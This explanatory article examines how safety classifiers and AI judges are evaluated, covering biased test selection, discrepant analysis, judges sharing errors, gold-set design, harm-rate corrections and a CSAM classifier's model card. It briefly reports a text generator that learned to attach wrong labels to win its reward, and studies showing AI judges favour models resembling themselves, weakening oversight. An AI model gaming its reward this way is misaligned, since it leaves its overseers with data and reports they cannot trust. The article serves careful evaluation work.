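Lin, Wang and colleagues tested classifiers only on messages that people had labelled. Perspective's labels never counted as correct answers, but Perspective still influenced which messages were in the test. If it gave a toxic message a score near zero, that message was left out, so a classifier that would also have missed it was not penalised. The trial suggests that this happened to about 11 of some 540 toxic messages in the first batch, so the effect on most scores should be small. The test also leaves out thousands of easy harmless messages, which helps classifiers that flag almost everything. HateBERT, an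 older model, had a precision of only 6.3% on the test, and it might have done even worse on ordinary traffic.

### Choosing the labellers and the cases

A dataset labelled by people can also contain labels from models. In *AEGIS2.0*, a safety dataset from the chip company Nvidia, at least three people labelled each item, but they labelled whole conversations (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). If a chatbot refuses a request for a bomb recipe, the conversation is unsafe because of the request, but the reply is safe. The researchers therefore needed a separate label for the reply in each conversation that people had marked unsafe, and they got it from a majority vote of three models, two from Mistral and one from Google.

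They chose these models, and the instructions for them, by how well their labels correlated with WildGuard's. WildGuard's licence discouraged them from using it directly. GPT-4's judgments could therefore have affected the Aegis labels indirectly, through WildGuard's training data, even though no OpenAI model took part in the vote.

If the choice of labellers favoured WildGuard, it should do especially well on the Aegis replies. It should have less of an advantage on the Aegis prompts, where the labels came from people. These are the F1 scores that Ghosh and colleagues report, with the better of two 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard models for comparison:

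| Test set | Task | WildGuard | Best Llama Guard | WildGuard's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Prompts | 81.9 | 77.3 | 4.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | Replies | 83.5 | 67.4 | 16.1 |
| WildGuardTest | Prompts | 88.9 | 76.8 | 12.1 |
| WildGuardTest | Replies | 75.4 | 70.0 | 5.4 |

WildGuard's lead is larger for prompts than for replies on its own test set, but on Aegis it is more than three times as large for replies as for prompts. That fits the suspicion, but another explanation is also plausible. Ghosh and colleagues had a model write 5,200 refusals to balance the data, and WildGuard was trained specifically to recognise refusals. Human labels for a few hundred of the replies would show which explanation matters more.

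The votes were useful for training. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced them with the labels for whole conversations, their classifier's F1 on the replies in WildGuardTest fell from 75.3 to 51.1. But a label source that is good enough for training can still give one classifier an unfair advantage in a test.

Choosing the test cases can have a similar effect. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for cleaning training data at Apple. The method removes examples whose labels a trained model still fits badly, and it uses language models as judges. A later step drops the worst-fitting 20%. The removed examples probably include many wrong labels, because when the researchers rewarded a text generator for producing examples that were difficult for the classifier, the generator soon learned to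 attach the wrong labels to ordinary text. But some badly fitting examples are hard cases with correct labels.

Cleaning the training data this way does not make a test circular, because it does not change the test data. It raised the classifier's F1 on all four test sets, for example from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat, but a second measure of performance fell slightly on two of them.

The same filter would distort a test set. Suppose people label 1,000 replies correctly and an AI judge labels 100 of them differently. Two classifiers each get 900 replies right. One was trained on the judge's labels and repeats 80 of the judge's mistakes, along with 20 of its own. The other is unrelated to the judge and shares only 10 of its mistakes. If a developer drops the 100 replies on which the judge and the people disagree, the first classifier is right on 880 of the remaining 900, or 97.8%, and the second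 on 810, or 90%. The two are equally accurate on the full set, but the filtered set shows a gap of almost eight points, even though all its labels are correct.

Circularity is a concern whenever a model helps to remove "ambiguous" test cases, as GPT-4o did in McKenzie and colleagues' study of high-stakes conversations. Some of these cases are ambiguous and have no correct label. Others are clear to a careful person and difficult only for the model, and these could show whether a classifier had learned to avoid errors in its training labels.

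### Checking only the disagreements

After people had labelled WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same items and rechecked every label where it disagreed with the annotators' majority vote. Although people made the final decision, this check could not catch mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators both made.

Medical researchers once used the same procedure, called discrepant analysis, to evaluate DNA-based tests for chlamydia. The older method, growing the bacteria in a laboratory, misses many infections. When the two methods disagreed, researchers ran a further test and treated its result as the truth, but they did not retest samples on which the methods agreed. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, criticised this as biased in favour of the new test. Retesting only the disagreements can turn them into agreements but never the reverse, so the new test's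 score can only stay the same or rise.

The same thing can happen with safety labels. Suppose people label 1,000 replies and get 100 wrong. GPT-4 also gets 100 wrong, including 40 of the same ones. People and GPT-4 disagree on 120 replies, and each side is right on 60 of them. Reviewers recheck all 120 and get every one right. This corrects 60 human mistakes, so the share of correct labels rises from 90% to 96%. GPT-4 made the same 40 mistakes that remain in the labels, so the test counts its answers to those replies as right.

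The next table compares GPT-4 with two other classifiers, a student and an unrelated classifier, that are also right on 90% of the replies. Before the check, each of the three shares 40 mistakes with the human labels. The student has copied 80% of GPT-4's mistakes, so it makes 32 of the 40 that remain after the check. The unrelated classifier makes 16.

| | True accuracy | Score before the check | Score after the check |
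|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 88% | 94% |
| Student of GPT-4 | 90% | 88% | 92.4% |
| Unrelated classifier | 90% | 88% | 89.2% |

The check gives GPT-4 a lead of almost five points when the correct result is a tie, and GPT-4's student gets about two thirds of that advantage.

GPT-4's higher score is not evidence that the labels have improved. Suppose the reviewers had tossed a coin for each of the 120 disputed replies. They would have sided with GPT-4 about 60 times, and its score would again have risen to 94%. But they would have introduced as many errors as they corrected, so the share of correct labels would have stayed at 90%.

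If GPT-4 disagreed with the annotators as often on WildGuardTest as it did in Rao and colleagues' audit of its training labels, the reviewers would have rechecked about 140 labels for harmful prompts, 310 for harmful replies and 90 for refusals. Harmful replies are the main worry because the annotators agreed only moderately with one another on them, so a reviewer could often have defended either label. The reviewers also knew that GPT-4 disagreed with every label they rechecked, which may have swayed some of their decisions.

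The check can be defended because it removes real mistakes with little work. In the example, rechecking only 12% of the replies removes 60 of the 100 wrong labels and brings the unrelated classifier's score closer to its true value. Disagreements with a model can also expose errors that nobody would otherwise have looked for, like those in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess database. Checking them is an excellent use of time for someone who wants the most accurate training labels.

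Whether the check undermines a result depends on which models are compared. It cannot plausibly explain WildGuard's 12-point lead over Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardTest's prompts, but it could explain much of GPT-4's lead of about two points over WildGuard on harmful replies. That smaller lead is therefore weaker evidence that WildGuard failed to improve on its source.

ToxicChat used GPT-4 in a similar way, but only to look for toxic messages among those that its annotators had marked non-toxic. If GPT-4 and the annotators both missed a toxic message, it stayed in the data as non-toxic. The check also could not correct harmless messages that the annotators had wrongly marked as toxic.

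### Does a judge from another company help?

One remedy is to train on one company's labels and test on another's, though this doesn't remove mistakes the companies' models share. Mo and colleagues used three companies' models in GuardZoo because, they write, the mixture "mitigates provider-specific alignment biases". Mixing models probably does remove some mistakes, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's panel of differently biased judges did.

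In the next example, a student and an unrelated classifier each label 900 of 1,000 replies correctly. The student copied 80 of its judge's 100 mistakes and made 20 of its own. The unrelated classifier's errors are independent of every judge's. The second judge is also wrong on 100 replies.

| Who labels the test | Student's score | Unrelated classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own judge | 96% | 82% |
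| A second judge that shares half of the first judge's mistakes | 88% | 82% |
| A second judge whose mistakes are independent of the first's | 82% | 82% |

Changing the judge removes the student's false advantage only if the two judges' errors are independent. If the judges share half their mistakes, the student still appears six points better than an equally accurate rival.

Real models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to have more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models, which developers would most like to use as judges, had highly correlated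 errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models improved. If that trend has continued, using a judge from a different company is less of a safeguard now than it was for earlier models.

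A student's training data can also link it to the judge that evaluates it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this "preference leakage" in their paper of that name. They trained students on text generated by one language model, then had language models judge the students' answers. Judges favoured students trained on text from the judge itself, from a model in the same family, or from a model related to it by direct descent. These students wrote chat replies, so the judges could have been responding to a familiar style. A safety classifier's labels have no style, but the classifier can still inherit its source's boundary between safe and harmful.

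Both effects are reasons to avoid a judge closely related to the label source, but the company's name is not a reliable guide. The Aegis labels came from Mistral and Google models, but their selection depended on a classifier that had learned from GPT-4. In Sandoval and Topcu's comparison, GPT-5-Nano's kappa was only 0.766 on the dataset where GPT-4 had supplied most of the labels, even though both are OpenAI models. One likely reason is that GPT-5-Nano applied a different policy, which counted a promise to help with a harmful request as unsafe even if the reply contained nothing harmful.

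## How should an independent gold set be built and used?

AI judges from different companies share mistakes, so developers can't use a different judge to settle whether a classifier has corrected the labels it was trained on. They have to compare both the classifier and the rules or judge that labelled its data against labels that neither influenced. A few hundred such labels can be enough to show which of the two is more accurate, but finding out how much harm they both miss takes far more.

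### Write the policy first

Annotators need a written policy, and the developer should settle it before seeing any of the student's results. Otherwise it is tempting to adjust the definition of harm until the student looks good.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes requests for harmful content from harmless requests that carry a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. If the policy doesn't cover the dose question, each annotator will make up their own rule.

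The policy also needs a rule for cases that fit more than one label. Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026), in *Beyond English and Evasion*, used a decision tree for ChiSafe-PAS, a set of 1,897 Chinese prompts about self-harm, drugs, fraud and satire. Annotators first ask whether a prompt requests specific information that would enable harm, in which case the chatbot should refuse. If it doesn't, they ask whether it expresses distress or is satire, in which case the chatbot should redirect the conversation. A prompt that only looks harmful should get a normal answer. Because the order is fixed, a desperate message that also asks for a method of self-harm counts as a request for the method.

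### Sample from real use

The test cases should come from the traffic that the classifier will screen. Developers should leave out near-copies of training examples, because the classifier may have memorized their labels.

Because harm is rare, a plain random sample wastes most of the annotators' time. It is more efficient to run the student and its label source on all the traffic, sort the replies into four groups by the two labels, and have people label a random sample from each group. Here is an invented example with 100,000 replies:

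| | Replies in the group | Labelled by people | Harmful among those | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and student both flag | 1,500 | 200 | 140 | 1,050 |
| Only the judge flags | 500 | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Only the student flags | 300 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Both pass | 97,700 | 1,000 | 2 | 195 |

The last column scales each sample up to the size of its group. Adding up the groups gives a score for the judge and the student:

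| | Judge | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught | 1,150 | 1,170 |
| Harmful replies missed | 315 | 295 |
| False alarms | 850 | 630 |
| Total errors | 1,165 | 925 |

The student corrected about 520 of the judge's labels and made about 280 new mistakes, a net gain of 240. Allowing for sampling error, the gain is probably between 170 and 310, so this student is more accurate than the judge. Nearly all of the gain comes from fewer false alarms. The student also seems to catch 20 more harmful replies, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

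Harmful replies are hardest to count in the group that both models pass. Finding two in a sample of 1,000 is consistent with about 24 to 700 in the whole group, so the student's sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 90%. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison with the judge, because both models miss the same harmful replies in this group.

Developers can narrow that range by sampling more heavily where rare harms are likely. They might use user reports, a keyword search or a lower score threshold to find suspicious replies that both models passed. Every reply must still have some chance of selection, and developers must know that chance. A selected reply that had a one-in-five chance counts as five replies, and one that had a one-in-100 chance counts as 100. Without these weights, the 1,600 labels in the example would give an estimate that 16% of all replies are harmful, instead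 of about 1.5%.

Using the two models to select cases does not make the test circular, because people supply every label and the weights correct for the uneven selection. People also label a random sample of the cases where the models agree, so they can find mistakes that both models made, which rechecking only the disagreements would miss.

### Hide the models' answers

Annotators should not see either model's label, score or explanation. They also should not know which group a reply came from, so the developer should shuffle the groups together.

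*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether a reply breaks a written policy. A legal expert reviewed the system's verdicts and reasoning on 33 cases about privacy and intellectual property, and agreed with it on 31 of them (93.9%). But someone who has just read a well-argued verdict may accept it without judging the case independently. To measure the system's accuracy, the expert would have to decide each case before seeing the system's answer.

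The same applies to labels from other people. One person wrote all the prompts in ChiSafe-PAS and gave them their main labels, and a more experienced annotator then reviewed each decision. The review probably removed some mistakes, but it cannot show how often two people working independently would have chosen the same label.

In a better process, at least two people label each case separately and a third person settles disagreements. Developers should keep the original labels, because they show which cases were difficult.

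Once the labels are final, the developer should score the student, the label source with its original instructions, and the untrained version of the student's model on the same cases.

### Test the mistakes the source is known to make

A sample of real traffic may contain few of the cases that best show whether a classifier has learned the target concept or only copies its labeller. Developers can write or collect these cases separately.

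For a keyword rule, the most useful tests change the keyword without changing the meaning, or the reverse. Take the earlier rule that labels a reply harmful if it contains "Step 1". Four texts are enough to test what a student has learned from it:

| | With "Step 1" | Rewritten as a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary guide | Rule says harmful | Rule gives no label |
| Cake recipe | Rule says harmful | Rule gives no label |

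A student that has learned to recognize harm should give one label to both versions of the burglary guide and another to both versions of the recipe. A student that has learned only the rule will change its label when "Step 1" is removed, but not when burglary is replaced with baking. With many such sets, a developer can report how often a change of wording changes the student's label and how often a change of meaning does. The paragraph versions also test coverage expansion, because the rule does not label them.

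Similar tests can help detect mistakes a student has learned from an AI judge. The judge in *SARSteer* wrongly flagged refusals that were followed by harmless discussion of the same subject. A test writer could keep the opening refusal and the subject but replace the harmless advice with real instructions. A student that flags both versions has probably learned the judge's mistake, while one that passes both may be relying on the refusal, as some other judges do.

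ChiSafe-PAS imitates the way real users disguise harmful requests. Its prompts replace sensitive words with slang, emoji or Latin spellings of Chinese words, and also present harmful requests as curiosity. The dataset includes harmless decoys too, but Zaghouani and colleagues spread them unevenly across subjects. Of the 147 self-harm prompts with complete labels, 76 should get a normal answer, but all 501 drug prompts should get a refusal and all 397 satirical prompts should get a redirection. A classifier could therefore score perfectly on drugs and satire just by recognising the subject.

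A test built only from the judge's known mistakes favours any student that disagrees with the judge. Suppose a developer collects 200 replies that the judge mislabelled. The judge scores zero on them, while a student that contradicted it at random on 10% of all replies would get about 20 right. To show that this is not a real improvement, the test also needs 200 similar replies that the judge labelled correctly, on which the same student would make about 20 new mistakes.

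Another useful check is to rerun the judge on the examples it mislabelled. If some of its errors were random, the judge will correct them on a rerun, so a student that also corrects them hasn't shown that it learned more than the judge.

Results on targeted tests should stay separate from results on real traffic, because a student's failure rate on disguised prompts doesn't measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

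### When careful people disagree

Gold labels have errors too. The three annotators of WildGuardTest had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.50 on whether replies were harmful. This means they split two to one on about 37% of replies if half their labels were "harmful", or on 24% if a fifth were.

Annotators agreed on 81.68% of labels in BeaverTails, an earlier safety dataset that Ji, Liu and colleagues published in 2023. If every case has one right answer and annotators make mistakes independently, each annotator is right about 90% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be right 97% of the time. Labels that accurate are good enough to show that one classifier is ten points better than another, but not to confirm a one-point lead. Voting also doesn't remove mistakes that the annotators share.

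Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, and sometimes because they interpret the policy differently. Suppose a worried parent asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and the chatbot gives the figure. One annotator marks the reply harmful because they overlooked the parent's explanation. Another read the explanation but still marks the reply harmful, because they believe the policy forbids stating a dangerous dose to anyone. The first annotator will probably change the label when someone points out what they missed. The second has found a gap in the policy, which would stay hidden if the other annotators simply outvoted them.

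Discussion between annotators can help separate the two. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI safety research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. *TASTE* kept only the comparisons the researchers felt strongly confident about. Even then, it estimated that another researcher would agree with just 77% of the 92 final labels. Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

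Judging a research proposal is harder than recognising a bomb recipe, so annotators should agree more often about harmful content than they did about proposals. Two of the method's problems would still carry over. A confident annotator may persuade another to change a correct label, which is another reason to keep the original labels. Keeping only confident labels also removes borderline cases, so the score measures performance only on clear cases. This is still less damaging than letting a model choose which cases to remove.

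For cases that remain disputed after discussion, the developer can clarify the policy and label them again, or report them separately. It makes little sense to count a student model's label as wrong when two out of five careful people chose the same one.

A different policy can also change labels on which everyone agreed. Suleymanov and colleagues describe a reply from the JailJudge dataset that gave instructions for treating diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The dataset labels it safe, but they call it unsafe under the policy of MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, because it presents false information as fact. In another example, a chatbot promised to write fake news but had not yet written any. The dataset also labels this reply safe, and Suleymanov and colleagues again disagree.

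They call the original labels incorrect, which may be right for the diabetes advice. The promise is less clear, since a policy could reasonably forbid only the fake news itself. They also found these examples by checking only cases where their own system disagreed with the human labels.

The choice of policy may even change which classifier ranks first. On a sample of JailJudge, the classifier built by that dataset's creators was right 92% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Suleymanov and colleagues also had three annotators apply the MLCommons policy to replies from nine kinds of attack. On those labels, OpenAI's model led by 91.9% to 88.7%. The researchers attribute the model's strong result to instructions that follow the MLCommons categories. The two tests used different replies, so the policy may not explain the whole reversal.

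### Experts and real outcomes

Some items need expert annotators. Deciding whether a chemistry answer gives real help may take a chemist, just as the questions from cancer patients in the CG-Probes study needed doctors. But experts don't always need a professional qualification. The main annotator for ChiSafe-PAS was an undergraduate who knew the slang of Chinese online communities, which many safety researchers would have missed.

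Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to send them only the cases that need their knowledge. If ordinary annotators choose those cases, the experts should also check a random sample of the rest. Otherwise, no expert will see the dangerous answers that look harmless to the annotators.

The outcome of a case can sometimes settle it better than anyone's opinion. An investigation may confirm that an account was running scams, or a test program may show whether an AI agent's code works. Such outcomes are usually available only for cases that somebody investigated, often because a classifier flagged them. A company that investigates only flagged accounts learns nothing about the criminals its classifier missed. A ban is also a company's decision rather than proof of misuse. If the company bans accounts because the classifier scored them highly, using those bans to test the classifier is circular.

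### Correcting a harm rate

A small gold set can also make a judge's labels on a much larger collection more useful. If researchers know a judge's sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, they can work out how many of its flags to expect. When a share $\theta$ of the replies is truly harmful, the judge flags the share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0).$$

The first part of the sum is correct flags and the second is false alarms. Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests, and that Lee and colleagues recommend for AI judges:

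$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

When annotators checked the *SARSteer* judge, its sensitivity was 0.984 and its specificity was 0.863. Suppose this judge flags 20% of a new collection. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.20 + 0.863 - 1}{0.863 + 0.984 - 1} = \frac{0.063}{0.847} \approx 7.4\%.$$

Nearly two thirds of the flags are therefore false alarms. This judge overstates the harm rate in any collection where fewer than about 90% of the replies are harmful.

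The annotators checked only 500 replies, so the judge's error rates are uncertain. If the new collection is very large, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the true harm rate runs from about 3% to 11%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the specificity. The corrected rate would be 11.3% if the specificity were 0.90, but zero if it were 0.80.

The judge's specificity could easily differ in ordinary traffic, because the replies in the audit all answered harmful requests. The judge would probably raise far fewer false alarms on replies about recipes and homework. The correction still works if the share of harmful replies changes, but it fails if the judge becomes better or worse at recognising them.

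Lee and colleagues give a guide to the number of human labels needed. In one of their examples, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% flags 30% of cases. They estimate that about 200 human labels, half of them positive, would make the 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points. (Their published formula gives about 180 labels of each kind, so the 200 may refer to each class.)

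To get more from the same number of labels, they also suggest starting with about ten cases of each class, estimating the judge's error rates, and then collecting more of the class that contributes most to the uncertainty. For the *SARSteer* judge at a harm rate of 7.4%, the ideal mix would have about 34 safe replies for every unsafe one. Researchers can't sort replies by their true label in advance, but a random sample from this collection would already be about 93% safe.

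### How many human labels can a judge save?

Prediction-powered inference uses the same ingredients differently. It starts with the harm rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it if the judge's flags suggest that the sample was unusual. In the version that Fiedler (2026) describes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{sample}}),$$

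where $\bar Y$ is the share of the sample that people labelled harmful, $\hat p_{\text{sample}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ are the shares that the judge flagged in the sample and in the rest of the collection, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the adjustment. If the judge flagged 22% of the sample but 20% of the rest, the sample probably contained slightly too many harmful replies, so the estimate moves down. A poor judge gets a small $\lambda$ and has little influence.

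To compare the methods, suppose that people label 500 random replies from a large collection in which 7.4% are harmful, and that the *SARSteer* judge has labelled everything. These are the approximate 95% margins of error:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.3 percentage points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.9 percentage points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.4 percentage points |

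Here the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the judge. Its advantage is that it can use human labels from another collection, as long as the judge makes mistakes at the same rates there. A developer who can label a random sample of the collection in question should generally prefer prediction-powered inference.

Even that saves only about 31% of the human labels in this example. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In safety tests, this limit applies when the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model produces harm. It applies here because the *SARSteer* judge would be wrong on about 13% of these replies, and only 7.4% are harmful.

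This limit is hard to overcome when harm is rare. If 1% of replies are harmful, a judge must be right on more than 99% of all replies before it can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Sometimes a company only needs to know whether the harm rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that combines a small set of human labels with many labels from a judge. The test converts the limit on the harm rate into a limit on the judge's flag rate, then lowers the flag-rate limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

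Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 10% of a model's replies are harmful, using the 500 audited replies and 10,000 new ones labelled by the *SARSteer* judge. If exactly 10% were harmful, the judge should flag about 22.2%. To keep the risk of wrongly approving an unsafe model at 5%, the company should pass the model only if the judge flags fewer than 19.2%. A model with 20% of its replies flagged would fail, although its corrected harm rate is 7.4%. Labelling a million more replies with the judge would barely reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of it comes from the 314 safe replies in the audit.

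Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot replies, and found that it was often less likely than prediction-powered inference to approve a safe model. Its advantage is that it shows how the judge's misses and false alarms each affect the decision, which can help a company choose a better judge.

### When one correction covers two models

Correcting for a judge's errors is riskier when developers compare two models. The judge may make more errors on one model's replies than on the other's, so error rates measured once may not apply to both, although measuring them once takes less work.

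Suppose 5% of chatbot A's replies are harmful and 8% of chatbot B's are. The judge's sensitivity is 98% for both, but its specificity is 86% for A and 97% for B because A explains its refusals at length. The judge therefore flags 18.2% of A's replies and 10.6% of B's. If the developer corrects both figures with the error rates measured on B, the estimated harm rates are 16% for A and 8% for B, which makes A look twice as harmful as B even though it is safer.

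The shared correction could not have fixed this. It divides the difference between the two flag rates by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, known as Youden's $J$. The result always favours the same model as the raw flags, usually by a wider margin. $J$ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, so the correction magnifies any mistake more when the judge is poorer.

Fiedler found this problem in real data. He had judges mark two language models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. One judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B but 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. A shared correction produced an estimate that seemed certain but pointed in the wrong direction. The estimates were more reliable on mathematics questions, where the judges performed better and more evenly.

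In simulations with a true difference of five percentage points, the shared correction could also be worse than using the raw labels. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model and checking whether the two values differ. That requires human labels for both models, which removes much of the saving. Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe, because a small sample could easily miss a real one.

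### A corrected rate is not a score for the student

All these formulas estimate how common something is. To score a student, a developer also needs to know how often the student and the judge make mistakes on the same replies.

A change to the earlier example with 100,000 replies shows why. Suppose that 850 of the replies flagged by both models are harmful, instead of 1,050, and that 300 of those flagged only by the judge are harmful, instead of 100. The total number of harmful replies stays the same, as do the judge's sensitivity, specificity and agreement with the student. But the student now makes about 1,325 errors instead of 925, while the judge still makes 1,165.

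The human labels therefore have to cover replies that both models have also labelled, as in the four-group sample. Prediction-powered inference can use these labels to estimate the student's error rate. It combines human records of the student's errors with a rough guess based on where the student disagrees with the judge. The guess helps little when the student has copied many of the judge's mistakes. In the original version of the example, it would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 10%.

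### Offline and online tests of one classifier

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model card describes how developers built and tested a model and where it performs badly. This one separates offline evaluation, on a fixed set of labelled images, from online evaluation, on images from real services. ROOST, which provides free safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release, says it is the first model card for a CSAM classifier (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

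The card explains why precision can be very different on a test set and on a live service. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If half the images in the test set are abusive, its precision there is 99.9%. On a service where one upload in 10,000 is abusive, its precision is about 8%. A company that planned its review team around the first figure would have far too few reviewers.

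The offline tests are better at finding what the classifier misses, because the abusive images are already known. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children gave OpenAI access to data from past cases for training and testing. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report that the main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. A gold set needs enough cases from each group to reveal such a gap. Because past cases contain only images that somebody found, the test would not include a kind of image that every earlier method missed.

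The online tests measure how much work the classifier creates for reviewers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on user-uploaded images, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find about the same number, so precision would rise from 10% to about 19%.

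Reviewers can make this comparison by checking the images that either tool flags and counting each tool's correct flags. They don't need to know how many abusive images users uploaded in total. The comparison cannot reveal abusive images that both tools miss, so it complements the offline test but can't replace it.

Companies that tried the classifier early measured different things. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM, while at invideo AI one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The higher figure at fal doesn't show that the classifier works better there, because it covers only the most confident flags, and invideo AI's decisions to ban may depend on much more than the image.

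OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detectors. ROOST has begun its own research into their accuracy. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that without published results from other developers, nobody can tell whether their classifiers have the same racial gap.
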